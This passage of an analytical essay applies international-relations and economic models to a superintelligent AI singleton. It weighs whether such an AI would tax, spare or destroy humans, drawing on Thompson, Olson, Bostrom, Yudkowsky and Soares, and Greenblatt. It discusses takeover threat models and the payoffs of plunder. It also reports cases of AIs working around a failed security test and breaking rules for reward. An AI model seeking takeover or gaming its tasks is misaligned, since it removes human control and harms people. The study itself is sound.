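Jeffrey Taliaferro, another reviewer, asked why so few states resist if every country without nuclear weapons is in the same predicament. Monteiro admitted that he had no full answer beyond local rivalries and hostile ideologies. In his theory, nearly all weak states comply, and the unipole mostly leaves them alone. The theory explains why the few that resist are in danger but doesn't predict which states they will be, which limits its use for judging whom a dominant power will tolerate.

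### Is the world still unipolar?

Scholars in 2025 and 2026 disagreed about this, and the Munich Security Conference reported no agreement on whether the world had one pole, two, several or none. Lind argues in *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025) that it has two. She compared the great powers since 1820 with the leading state of their day and found that a typical one had about 27 percent of the leader's economic output. By her measure China has 130 percent of American output, while the Soviet Union never had more than about 44 percent. The Soviet Union matched American military spending and China spends only a third as much, but Lind points out that this takes about 2 percent of China's income and that China could spend far more. Russia, India, Germany and Japan fall short of her threshold.

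Mohan (2026), in *The Multipolar Delusion*, counts one pole. He puts China's economy at about two-thirds the size of America's, presumably because he doesn't adjust for lower Chinese prices as Lind seems to. But he differs from Lind mainly in requiring more of a pole, which must be able to send forces anywhere, lead alliances and absorb shocks to the whole system. In his view only the United States can. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, likewise held that the United States was less dominant than it had been but still well ahead of any other state. In an earlier article they had warned that polarity is too blunt a concept for tracking such changes, since analysts who use it can only say that everything has changed or that nothing has. They placed China in a class by itself, above the other major powers but well below the United States.

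Other writers think the world already has several poles. The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology* describes a "new multipolar world order", and IP Quarterly's *The Wider View* cites Emma Ashford's phrase "unbalanced multipolarity".

In Monteiro's theory, the danger to a weak state depends on whether it can find a sponsor, and recent events give this some support. When American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York for trial, China and Russia condemned the operation, but in Mohan's judgment neither "could meaningfully respond". The United States then worked with what remained of Maduro's government. Lind, writing shortly before the seizure, thought American pressure on Venezuela was a warning to nearby governments not to get too close to China. The episode is therefore consistent with weak states being in danger either because they lack a sponsor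 or because a rival is courting them. If Lind is right that China is a superpower, Venezuela also supports Wohlforth's doubt about sponsors, since the existence of a second superpower did not save Maduro.

Iran further complicates this view, because its location let it do serious harm to its attacker. It had no nuclear weapons, so in Monteiro's scheme it is a minor power that could not deter an attack. The United States and Israel attacked it in 2026, and the war spread across the region, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Brookings' *Has the US lost the Iran war?* (2026) reports that by May the United States was worse off than before the war and Iran controlled the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes.

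### Where the theory stops

Monteiro's theory covers a strongest state that can use its forces freely but does not control other states. If nuclear weapons spread to every minor power, the strongest state would lose that freedom and might no longer count as a unipole. If it instead gained control of every other state's external behaviour, it would be a hegemon in Monteiro's strict sense, and his theory "would no longer apply". He suggests that a state might become a hegemon by gaining the ability to destroy everyone else's nuclear weapons in a first strike, though he thinks this unlikely.

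A singleton is well past the second limit, since by Bostrom's definition it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The wars Monteiro describes happen mainly because a weak state builds weapons in the hope of deterring the unipole, and the unipole attacks for fear that it will succeed. If no weapons programme could succeed, neither side would have this reason to fight.

But the same change also removes a reason to avoid war. Monteiro assumes that even a unipole would prefer concessions to war, because war brings losses and destroys things it could have taken peacefully. A singleton might be able to get rid of a weaker population with almost no losses. In every case Monteiro studied, the unipole had something to fear from the weak and something to lose by fighting them, so his evidence cannot show what a dominant power does when neither is true.

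Wohlforth's more hopeful argument does not apply to a singleton either. The major powers could safely accommodate the United States because they kept nuclear weapons in reserve. Humans under a singleton would be more like the minor powers, relying on its goodwill with no such deterrent. Wohlforth also measures success by the absence of war, but there would be no wars if nobody could resist, whether the singleton protected humans, confined them or had already killed them.

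Monteiro's article ends by advising that "unparalleled relative power requires unequaled self-restraint". His reason is practical, since other states will build nuclear weapons and restrain the unipole if it doesn't restrain itself. A singleton would not have that reason to hold back.

His theory is more useful for the period before a singleton exists, when a state or an AI is far ahead but others can still arm against it. The transition "from anarchy to hierarchy" that Rendall and colleagues describe would include such a period. The leader would have a reason to strike resisters before they could deter it, and the resisters would have a reason to arm quickly. Both reasons would grow stronger if everyone could see that the leader was about to gain complete control, because the weaker side would be running out of time to prevent it.

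## The view that a superintelligence would tax humans, not destroy them

Monteiro's unipole has reason to hold back because war is costly and its victims may one day be able to deter it. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, considers a superintelligent ruler that has neither worry and gives human welfare no weight. In three of his four cases, nobody can punish it. He argues that it would probably still leave people alive and working, because ruined people produce little worth taking. He adapts the argument from an older theory about how bandits become kings.

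### The stationary bandit

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) begins with a puzzle from Chinese history. In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China, and each taxed his own territory heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and defeated the sizeable army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he took their money year after year, while a bandit gang robbed a place and moved on.

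Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next gang would take it. People who expect this stop producing things worth stealing. A bandit who settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes only part of each harvest gives his victims a reason to plant the next one, so over the years he collects more than he could by plunder. He also has a reason to forbid murder, since it leaves him fewer people to tax. Olson calls such a ruler a stationary bandit and thinks that most governments of large populations began this way rather than by agreement.

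A stationary bandit will even spend money on his subjects. Suppose he takes a third of everyone's income. A road that raises their income by 3 brings him 1, so he will build it if it costs him less than 1. This stake in his subjects' output is his encompassing interest, and the larger his share, the more such projects are worth paying for. But he also raises taxes until any further increase would shrink the economy so much that he collected less. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and rejects the comparison with a wolf hunting elk. (A rancher also decides how many cattle to keep and when to slaughter them, which Olson leaves out.)

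The argument holds only if the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and one with no future at all has the same incentives as a roving bandit. Subjects therefore had good reason to want their king to live long. The argument also requires subjects to produce more than it takes to keep and control them. According to Olson, hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile.

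A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), objects that the theory treats a ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Mao was about as secure as dictators get, yet the famine that followed his Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of his own subjects. This is a serious objection to the theory as history, but it may be weaker against Thompson, whose AI has a single material aim and no ideology to interfere with it. The objection would apply more strongly to an AI with aims more like Mao's.

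### When people can punish the AI or leave it

Thompson's usual example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and will buy or steal it, whichever uses fewer resources. Thompson thinks nearly any AI would economise like this, because waste would hinder any goal.

In his first case, human governments are still strong enough to punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI chooses whether to steal, and then the humans choose whether to punish it. Suppose the humans would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing the AI. They would punish it, and because the AI foresees this and would rather pay for zinc than be punished, it buys the zinc. If they would lose only 3 from the theft, punishing the AI would leave them worse off, so the AI steals. Humans would therefore put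 up with some theft, much as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

In the second case, governments can no longer punish the AI, because it can evade or undo anything they do to it, but equally strong AIs control other areas. If the AI takes everything, people can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. This gives it a reason to "skim", or take little enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". People can credibly threaten to leave only if some rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. The rival must also let them in, and the AIs must not agree to stop competing.

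### One AI without a rival

Thompson's third case is the closest to a singleton. People can neither punish the AI nor leave, so the model gives them no choices. The AI can trade, steal or tax. Taxation here is a milder form of theft than what Thompson calls stealing. The AI takes part of the zinc every year and leaves people enough that they have a reason to keep making it. They get nothing in return, whereas a warlord's subjects got protection from other bandits.

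Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets each year if it taxes instead. Thompson assumes that S > T > s. Buying zinc is worth less to the AI than any of these, so it never trades. The AI's patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a unit of zinc next year is worth to it today.

Taxing for ever is worth

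T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ).

Taking everything is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ).

The AI taxes if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S(1 − δ) + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains this year by plundering instead of taxing. The left-hand side is how far its income falls the year after, discounted for the delay.

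If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, for example, the AI taxes when δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. That threshold is not demanding, because an investor with a δ of 0.78 would turn down anything that returned less than about 29 percent a year.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than this. Unlike a human, a digital AI can keep backups and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He infers that some safety proposals could backfire. Several researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the short term, because these would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have little reason to preserve its tax base.

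A long life does not guarantee patience, though. Olson notes that war shortens a ruler's time horizon when he is unsure which territory he will keep, even if he expects to go on ruling somewhere. A superintelligence that feared a newer one might likewise plunder while it could. Thompson's assumption about patience is most plausible for a singleton, which has no such fear.

### If the AI earns more without people

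Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed the paper as a serious formal model of a subject that has few, but warned against treating any single paper as the final word. A formal model makes its assumptions easy to find, and this one depends heavily on T being larger than s.

Thompson gives two reasons for thinking s would be low. People who have lost everything have little incentive to make more zinc, and plunder may destroy their capacity to make it. But an AI that has taken everything also has the mines, the land and the power stations. If it can run them itself, s includes its own output from them, which could be more than people would have paid in tax.

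The next calculation is not in Thompson's paper. If S stays at 100 and T at 30, but s rises to 40, the AI taxes only if δ is at least 70/60, or about 1.17. Since δ is always below 1, the AI will not tax, however patient it is.

| Patience (δ) | Value of taxing for ever | Value of plunder if s = 10 | Value of plunder if s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 123 | 193 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 140 | 260 |
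| 0.9 | 300 | 190 | 460 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 1,090 | 4,060 |

When s, the AI's yearly income without people, is 10, patience protects people. When s is 40, patience puts them at greater risk, because plunder's advantage over taxation grows from 110 at a patience of 0.8 to 1,060 at 0.99. A very patient AI gives little weight to the first haul and mainly compares 30 a year with people to 40 a year without them.

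Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. If s is larger than T, the first two are enough. People can neither punish nor leave a singleton, so the outcome then depends on whether they are the most profitable use of the resources they live on. Thompson's reason to expect people to stay useful is that the AI's computing power would have better uses than making zinc.

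The value of s also rises as the AI gets better at running mines without people. In this example, an AI with a patience of 0.9 would stop taxing once s passed about 22. This threshold is well below 30 because plunder also brings a one-off haul of 100. Such an AI could rule as a moderate autocrat for decades and then turn on its subjects without any change in its aims. Nate Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a capable enough AI stops trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner".

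*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how this kind of dependence might erode. In the model, families of AI systems that leave more copies become more common, as in natural selection, without any system calculating what benefits it. Some systems use part of their resources to help humans, which leaves them less for copying. But systems in the same family share software and data centres, so one fault can disable them all at once. If humans then prefer to restore the systems that helped them, helping improves a family's chances of recovery and can spread.

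This protection disappears if humans cannot tell well enough which systems helped. It also disappears if the AIs become good enough at restoring themselves, even when human judgment is perfect. AI families can invest in that ability, so selection may remove the dependence on humans that made helping worthwhile. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favour some help for humans but too little to stop the human population from declining. Their most reassuring result is for AIs that cannot restore themselves at all, which in Thompson's terms means that s is very low. A shrinking human population then weakens the AIs too, and under the model's assumptions the AIs cannot drive humans to extinction.

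### One chance to take

In Thompson's fourth case, the AI has no long-term stake in people. For example, many AIs might have weak claims to the same zinc, each with one opportunity to grab it. Taxation would then be pointless, since an AI would have no future revenue to protect. Thompson takes his answer from Peter Leeson's work on how people traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

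Humans move first in this version. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI could steal that too, but it is so little that the AI would do better to spend its effort elsewhere. The AI can instead ignore the humans or pay them in advance for zinc they haven't produced yet. If the zinc is worth 30 to the AI and ignoring the humans is worth 20, it pays in advance as long as it values later delivery at least two-thirds as much as immediate delivery. The humans deliver because otherwise the AI would recover the debt by force. A less patient AI ignores them, and they go on living at subsistence level.

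Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse from each case to the next, but the payoffs in his last case don't seem to support this. When the AI pays in advance, humans get their highest payoff, the same as when they could punish it. They do far better than when the unrivalled AI taxes them. This result depends on the assumption that the AI can take whatever people have made but cannot make them work. An AI that nobody can punish could presumably force them to dig. And if machines could dig just as cheaply, it would hardly matter if humans refused to produce zinc.

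### Slavery and indifference

In his conclusion, Thompson treats slavery as a version of the third case. A slave-owning AI has a property right in what people produce and pays them nothing for it. It would still benefit from their productivity, so a patient AI would supply food, health care and education wherever these increased output in the long run, and would avoid torture that reduced output. Thompson thinks the AI's self-interest would therefore protect people from "gratuitous cruelty".

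An owner would still have reason to be cruel when cruelty is profitable, as human slave owners often found it to be. An owner also has an interest in total output rather than in each person, and that interest would not protect people who are too old or ill to produce more than they consume. The most profitable number of people might be far below eight billion, so humanity could survive as a species even if most people did not.

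Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal, but it might do great damage by accident, for instance through pollution. He applies an argument from the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that the victims of pollution can pay the polluter to stop if a deal is cheap enough to make and enforce. The victims have more reason to pay when the damage is worse.

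But humans would have to offer something the AI wants, and by assumption this AI is self-sufficient. Rendall and colleagues consider the most important danger to be that an AI would harm humans as a by-product of pursuing unrelated goals. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison of humanity to ants whose hill lies in the path of a hydroelectric project. The ants would have nothing to offer the engineers in exchange for sparing the hill.

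Another difficulty is that no court could hold a singleton to a bargain. This is also a problem for Thompson's suggestion that a taxing AI might limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more. Olson argued that an autocrat's promises are never fully credible, because he can overrule any judge. He found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had consistently respected their subjects' property. In his account, secure rights emerged where several groups were too evenly matched for any of them to take over, as in England after its civil wars.

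### Survival without freedom

Suppose people remain worth more to the AI than their resources, and the AI is patient. They would survive, but it would take as much as it could without discouraging them from working, and it could change the terms whenever it liked. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory, they would not be free. In his theory, one party dominates another if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in the other's life, whether or not it ever does, so even a slave with a kind master is unfree.

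In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies Pettit's test to a much gentler arrangement than any of Thompson's. In this arrangement, a superintelligence holds a limited office, such as checking that states comply with treaties, and at least tries to do the job it was given. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the office and must renew it periodically. Rost concludes that the AI would still dominate people.

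A superintelligence can be compared with a central bank, which also has considerable power and more expertise than the politicians who oversee it. But a legislature can still judge whether inflation is on target and change the bank's mandate if necessary. It might keep the legal right to intervene against a superintelligence but lose the practical ability to do so. Rost points out that reforming the institution responsible, the usual remedy for domination, would not help here because the domination comes from the gap in ability, not from the institution's design.

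Other safeguards would weaken at the same time. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a committee that can judge its results. But overseers who couldn't assess a superintelligence independently would be unable to follow its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions.

Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different objectives might reduce the problem by checking one another. Thompson's second case also has several AIs, but they protect people only because people can leave one for another. Being able to move to an AI that takes less helps them a great deal, but it gives them no say in how any of the AIs rule.

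An obvious objection to this analysis is that an entity humans by definition cannot understand is bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, while an algorithm used in criminal sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. That answers the charge that the tests are rigged fairly well, but it won't persuade someone who thinks living well matters more than having a say. Morgan Luck, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, has argued that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Thompson's superintelligence is not friendly, however, and its subjects would have doctors and schools only as long as these paid for themselves.

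## The view that a superintelligence would have no reason to keep humans

Thompson's superintelligence keeps people alive because it can tax them, but Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence could easily have better uses for the land, energy and matter that people depend on. It could take these without hating anyone, as long as it wanted other things and was strong enough to get them. Bostrom also doubts that the limits that have restrained powerful governments would restrain an AI.

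### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. An AI with such a lead could make itself a singleton. Bostrom asks whether it would, because the United States once had something like this lead and did not use it.

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts serious discussion of exploiting this monopoly, for instance by building up the arsenal and then threatening a nuclear attack. In 1946 the American government instead proposed an international authority for atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The American lead was smaller than it sounds, though, since the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947.

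Bostrom lists risk aversion among the things that hold human governments back. They are averse to risk because each gain matters less to them than the one before. Suppose a government holds one unit of territory and can gamble it on even odds of ending up with three units or none. The average result is 1.5 units, so an AI that values every unit equally would take the gamble. If the value of territory to the government grows only with the square root of the amount, the gamble is worth about 0.87 to it and keeping its territory is worth 1, so it declines.

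Governments also face dissent. A leader who plans to seize the world needs officers and officials, any of whom may refuse, leak the plan or turn the weapons on the leader. An AI could instead use copies of itself that share its goals. Governments may also accept moral prohibitions or settle for an outcome that is good enough. A nuclear war for world control would have killed millions of people and been very expensive, whereas a more advanced technology might allow a takeover with little loss of life or money.

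Bostrom claims only that an AI need not share these limits. One trained on human writing might pick up some of them. But he argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can't assume a superintelligence will be cautious or kind just because it is intelligent. *Superintelligence 8*, from an online reading guide to the book, summarises his takeover scenario, in which the AI eventually acts openly, "perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition". Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy it might then reach could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to simulate about 10⁵⁸ human lives.

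### Harm as a by-product

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would almost surely destroy humanity while doing something else. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review in The Argument, lists this as one of the book's three explicit premises, along with the claims that such an AI would be able to destroy humanity and that all existing plans to prevent it will fail. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

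*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the book's online supplement, describes how this might happen. The AI would start out on Earth, where it could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn other matter into probes bound for distant stars. Waiting would put some galaxies permanently out of its reach, because the universe is expanding. Later it might build a Dyson sphere, a vast collection of solar panels around the Sun, which would leave little sunlight for plants. In *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares adds that living things also store energy, and that an indifferent AI could use both that energy and the Sun's.

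Rendall and colleagues identify the same danger by drawing on international relations. The first two risks in their article, that a country might lose the race to superintelligence or provoke a war by racing, have precedents in earlier arms races. The third risk, losing control of the AI, has no such precedent, and it is the basis for their warning about an AI "hierarch". They note that several arguments for expecting an AI to seek power resemble neorealism, the theory that states seek power because no authority above them will protect them. Governments will want AIs that increase their own influence. Those that put less weight on power will tend to lose out to those that put more. Power, resources and survival also help with almost any goal, including one that no human wanted the AI to have.

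The comparison better explains how an AI might come to rule than what it would do next. In neorealist theory, states want power because they have rivals, and a singleton has none. Only the last of the three arguments still applies to a singleton, because more resources would help it reach its goals even if it were perfectly safe from attack. Rendall and colleagues mainly argue that the United States should not race, and they are careful about the odds, quoting Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either way about whether power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk.

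### What it would cost to spare humans

If people would die only because they are in the way, it matters how much an AI would lose by working around them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed in the comments on Soares's post that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would then lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually obtain.

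Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. It blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, out of a sphere of area 4πd², where d is its distance from the Sun, so its share is (r/2d)². Here r is 6,400 kilometres and d is 150 million kilometres.

Greenblatt doesn't show how he estimated how much a delay would lose, but a rough calculation supports him. A probe leaving today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach places now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year per year. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of that distance, so a year's delay loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of it.

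| What the AI would give up | Out of what | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | The Sun's output | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| 800 gigawatts, the energy 8 billion human bodies run on | The Sun's output | 1 in 480 trillion |
| One year's delay | The reachable universe | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| One month's delay | The reachable universe | 1 in 66 billion |

The second row is an extreme lower limit, since it leaves out the energy lost in growing food and everything else people use. An AI that supplied only this much energy might keep humans in a shelter on a ruined planet. Greenblatt considers this possible, and notes that running digital copies of human brains would take even fewer resources.

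Keeping humans would take so few of an AI's resources that a very weak motive might be enough. The AI might care a little about the species that made it. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they don't believe in. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI's preferences, which like human ones form in a messy way, would include nothing comparable. An AI might also keep humans out of caution, because it suspects that it is in a simulation built to test how it treats the weak, or expects to meet an alien civilisation that would reward it for having kept humans alive.

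### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) accepts that Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, but argues that this would not lead a superintelligence to leave Earth that light. The same fraction of the wealth of Bernard Arnault, a luxury-goods billionaire who had about $170 billion, would be $77.18. Arnault will not send that to a stranger who asks, because he would have to want to give it away, however small the sum. Nor will he trade it for a biscuit if he can get biscuits for less elsewhere.

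Readers of the LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, which is 1.3 million times $77. Another imagined Arnault taking over a small company that earned its founder $77 a year and making it extremely profitable, after which the founder asks him for $77 a year to avoid starving. This is closer to humanity's position, because people would be asking to keep something they already had. But Arnault would presumably pay out of sympathy or fear of embarrassment, and the two sides disagree about whether the AI would have any such motive. Yudkowsky says he meant only to refute the idea that an AI would leave people alone because the solar system is large, and he is right on that narrow point.

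He still has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. His simplest explanation is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Training for hard problems also rewards persistence, which he thinks carries over into unexpected situations. He gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model in a 2024 security test. The program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and made it output the answer. Rendall and colleagues cite more recent evidence of AIs knowingly breaking rules to get reward, including a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. These cases show AIs working around obstacles to finish a task, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited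 resources once the task was done.

Even an AI that cared somewhat about humans might not care enough to spare them. A year's delay would lose it only about a billionth of the reachable universe, but that is roughly a whole galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. Suppose an AI values human survival as much as a million stars and values each additional star as much as the last. It will not wait a year for humanity's sake, however many galaxies it already has. If extra stars matter less and less to it, the last galaxy is worth little and it can wait without losing much it values. Bostrom's point about diminishing returns therefore applies here too. An AI without them would be more willing to gamble on taking over, and afterwards its wealth would not make it generous.

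In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that cared slightly about humans would probably care in the wrong way. It might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or edit them into something it liked better, much as conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could. It might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. Some of these futures would be dreadful, but humans survive in several of them. Soares says he isn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. The two sides therefore disagree less about bare survival than the book's title suggests.

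### How much depends on one guess

In notes that he calls low-effort and very speculative, Greenblatt estimates that if AIs with the wrong goals have taken over, there is about an 85 percent chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that something stops such a motive from working at about 20 percent. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motive exists and is enough. A reader replying to him could not put the chance of even a slight motive above 10 to 15 percent, which would lower the combined figure to about 10 percent.

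Greenblatt gives three reasons why a small motive to keep humans alive might not be enough to save them. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay would seem a large loss. It might never act on its least important aims, as often happens in human organisations. Or several AIs might be racing one another, so that any AI that slowed down for humanity's sake would lose a large share of everything to the others. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

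A singleton has no rivals to race, so the argument that keeping humans would take few resources is strongest in that case. Thompson's argument is weakest there, because it says people are better off when they can move from one AI to another. Rival AIs might protect people by competing for them, but they might also kill people by competing for other resources.

Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance of human extinction after an AI takeover and expects about half of all living people to die. These estimates combine the risk that many people die in the takeover itself, when a weaker AI might find mass killing the surest way to win, with the risk that a few AIs might actively want people dead or altered.

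### San Marino

Some weak polities have survived among much stronger ones, apparently because they were hardly worth taking. One of the best known is San Marino, a republic of 61 square kilometres near Italy's Adriatic coast. In February 1797 it had a few thousand inhabitants, and Napoleon's army was marching through the Papal States around it. The French demanded that San Marino arrest the bishop of Rimini, who had fled there, and threatened to send in troops. The government promised to do what it could, and the bishop got away. Napoleon still sent the mathematician Gaspard Monge to offer the republic friendship, wheat, four cannon and extra territory. San Marino declined the territory, presumably because its neighbours would have wanted it back once the French had gone.

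Over the next few years Napoleon destroyed the Venetian republic, annexed Genoa and gave Lucca to his sister. In 1808 he added the last of the land around San Marino to his Kingdom of Italy, which then surrounded the republic until his fall in 1814. No foreign power could protect it during those years, and the British navy could do little for a landlocked state. Napoleon could have annexed San Marino by decree, but he left it alone.

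This is good evidence that a ruler with nothing to fear may spare a weak state when the gain from taking it is tiny. But Napoleon was not purely indifferent. In 1797 he was a general of the French Republic, and an ancient little republic was a useful friend to display. He also appears to have liked the place. A slight preference was enough because he had so little to gain by taking it, which is how Christiano and Greenblatt expect slight concern to work.

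Being worth little did not always protect small states. France annexed Monaco in 1793, and in 1812 it absorbed Andorra, a cluster of poor Pyrenean valleys, along with neighbouring Catalonia. San Marino lost its independence for a few months in 1739 and 1740, when Cardinal Alberoni, the pope's governor in the region, occupied it. Its citizens appealed to the pope, who restored the republic. An ambitious subordinate may want a territory too small to interest his ruler, and an indifferent ruler has no reason to reverse the seizure.

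Other powers' opinions mattered more during Italian unification. By the end of 1860 the Kingdom of Sardinia had taken all the land around San Marino, and the new Italian state could easily have occupied it. Instead, Italy signed a treaty of friendship with the republic in 1862. Gratitude probably played a part, since San Marino had sheltered the nationalist leader Giuseppe Garibaldi as he fled Austrian troops in 1849. Appearances probably mattered too. Italy had justified its annexations by holding popular votes, and Austria still refused to recognise the new kingdom, so seizing a republic that had not asked to join would have been awkward. But San Marino had no guarantee from the great powers like the one Belgium had received in 1839. Outside protection explains some of San Marino's survival in 1862, but very little of its survival between 1808 and 1814.

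San Marino is also famous partly because it is unusual. The Holy Roman Empire contained roughly 300 territories in 1789, but the German Confederation that replaced it in 1815 had only 39 members. Stronger neighbours had absorbed most of the others. Few of these were worth much individually, and their inhabitants generally stayed where they were.

A more basic difference between San Marino and humanity under a singleton is the effort needed to spare them. Napoleon could spare San Marino by doing nothing, while annexing it meant sending officials and collecting taxes from poor farmers. An AI that was rebuilding the solar system would have to go out of its way to spare people, and if it were indifferent to them, they would die. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that solar panels closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so it would be difficult to maintain a gap that kept Earth in sunlight.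 The AI would also have to aim the panels' waste heat away from the planet.

Large building projects are closer to that situation. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the United States Army built the Garrison Dam on the Missouri River in North Dakota. The reservoir flooded about 150,000 acres of the Fort Berthold reservation, including nearly all the good farmland of the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara, and forced most of the people living there to leave their homes. The engineers wanted flood control and electricity, and had no quarrel with the tribes. Congress paid compensation and the government moved the families to higher ground before the water rose, but it did not care enough about them to let them keep their valley.

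## Is ruling through the weak cheaper than replacing them?

San Marino kept its government because taking it over was hardly worth the trouble. Many other weak governments have survived because a stronger state found them useful. They already collected taxes, settled disputes and kept order, and a conqueror who got rid of them would have had to send officials and soldiers to do the same work. A singleton would have this reason to keep human governments only while ruling through them took fewer resources than doing the work itself.

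The political scientist David Lake argues in *Indirect Rule* (2024) that the United States built much of its international position by finding groups in other countries that wanted roughly what it wanted, and helping them govern in exchange for policies it preferred. He had earlier presented the mathematics in conference slides titled *How to Run an Empire* (Lake 2020). The slides begin with two of these allies, Adolfo Díaz, who was twice president of Nicaragua between 1911 and 1929, and Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor of West Germany. Lake thinks the difference between such cases depends on how many people the ally represents. A small allied group has to rule as an autocracy, and its subjects regard American influence as illegitimate. If the group is large, it can win elections, and the relationship looks voluntary.

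### Lake's model

In the model, a weaker country's policy, such as how well it protects foreign-owned mines, is a point on a line from 0 to 1. The dominant state wants it at 1 and the local opposition wants it at 0. The group that might ally with the dominant state wants something in between. If policy ends up at x, the dominant state gets σx, where σ is the value of what it has at stake in the country.

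If the dominant state does not interfere, policy ends up at

x = λπ,

where π is how hard the allied group pushes and λ is the competence of its leader. If the dominant state supports the group, policy moves to

x = λ(π + γ).

The dominant state then spends γ, its governance costs, to keep a subordinate government in place and compliant. Part of this spending helps that government suppress the opposition, and the rest buys concessions it would not otherwise make.

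The dominant state can also fight. It wins with probability p and sets policy at 1. If it loses, policy stays at λπ. It pays the cost of the war, c, in both cases, so fighting is worth

pσ + (1 − p)σλπ − c.

Suppose the stakes are 10, the leader's competence is 0.8, the group's push is 0.4, support costs 0.3 and the chance of victory is 0.9.

| What the dominant state does | Resulting policy | Its payoff |
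|---|---|---|
| Leaves the country alone | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Supports the allied group | 0.56 | 5.6 − 0.3 = 5.3 |
| Fights, at a cost of 5 | 1 if it wins, 0.32 if it loses | 9.32 − 5 = 4.32 |
| Fights, at a cost of 3 | 1 if it wins, 0.32 if it loses | 9.32 − 3 = 6.32 |

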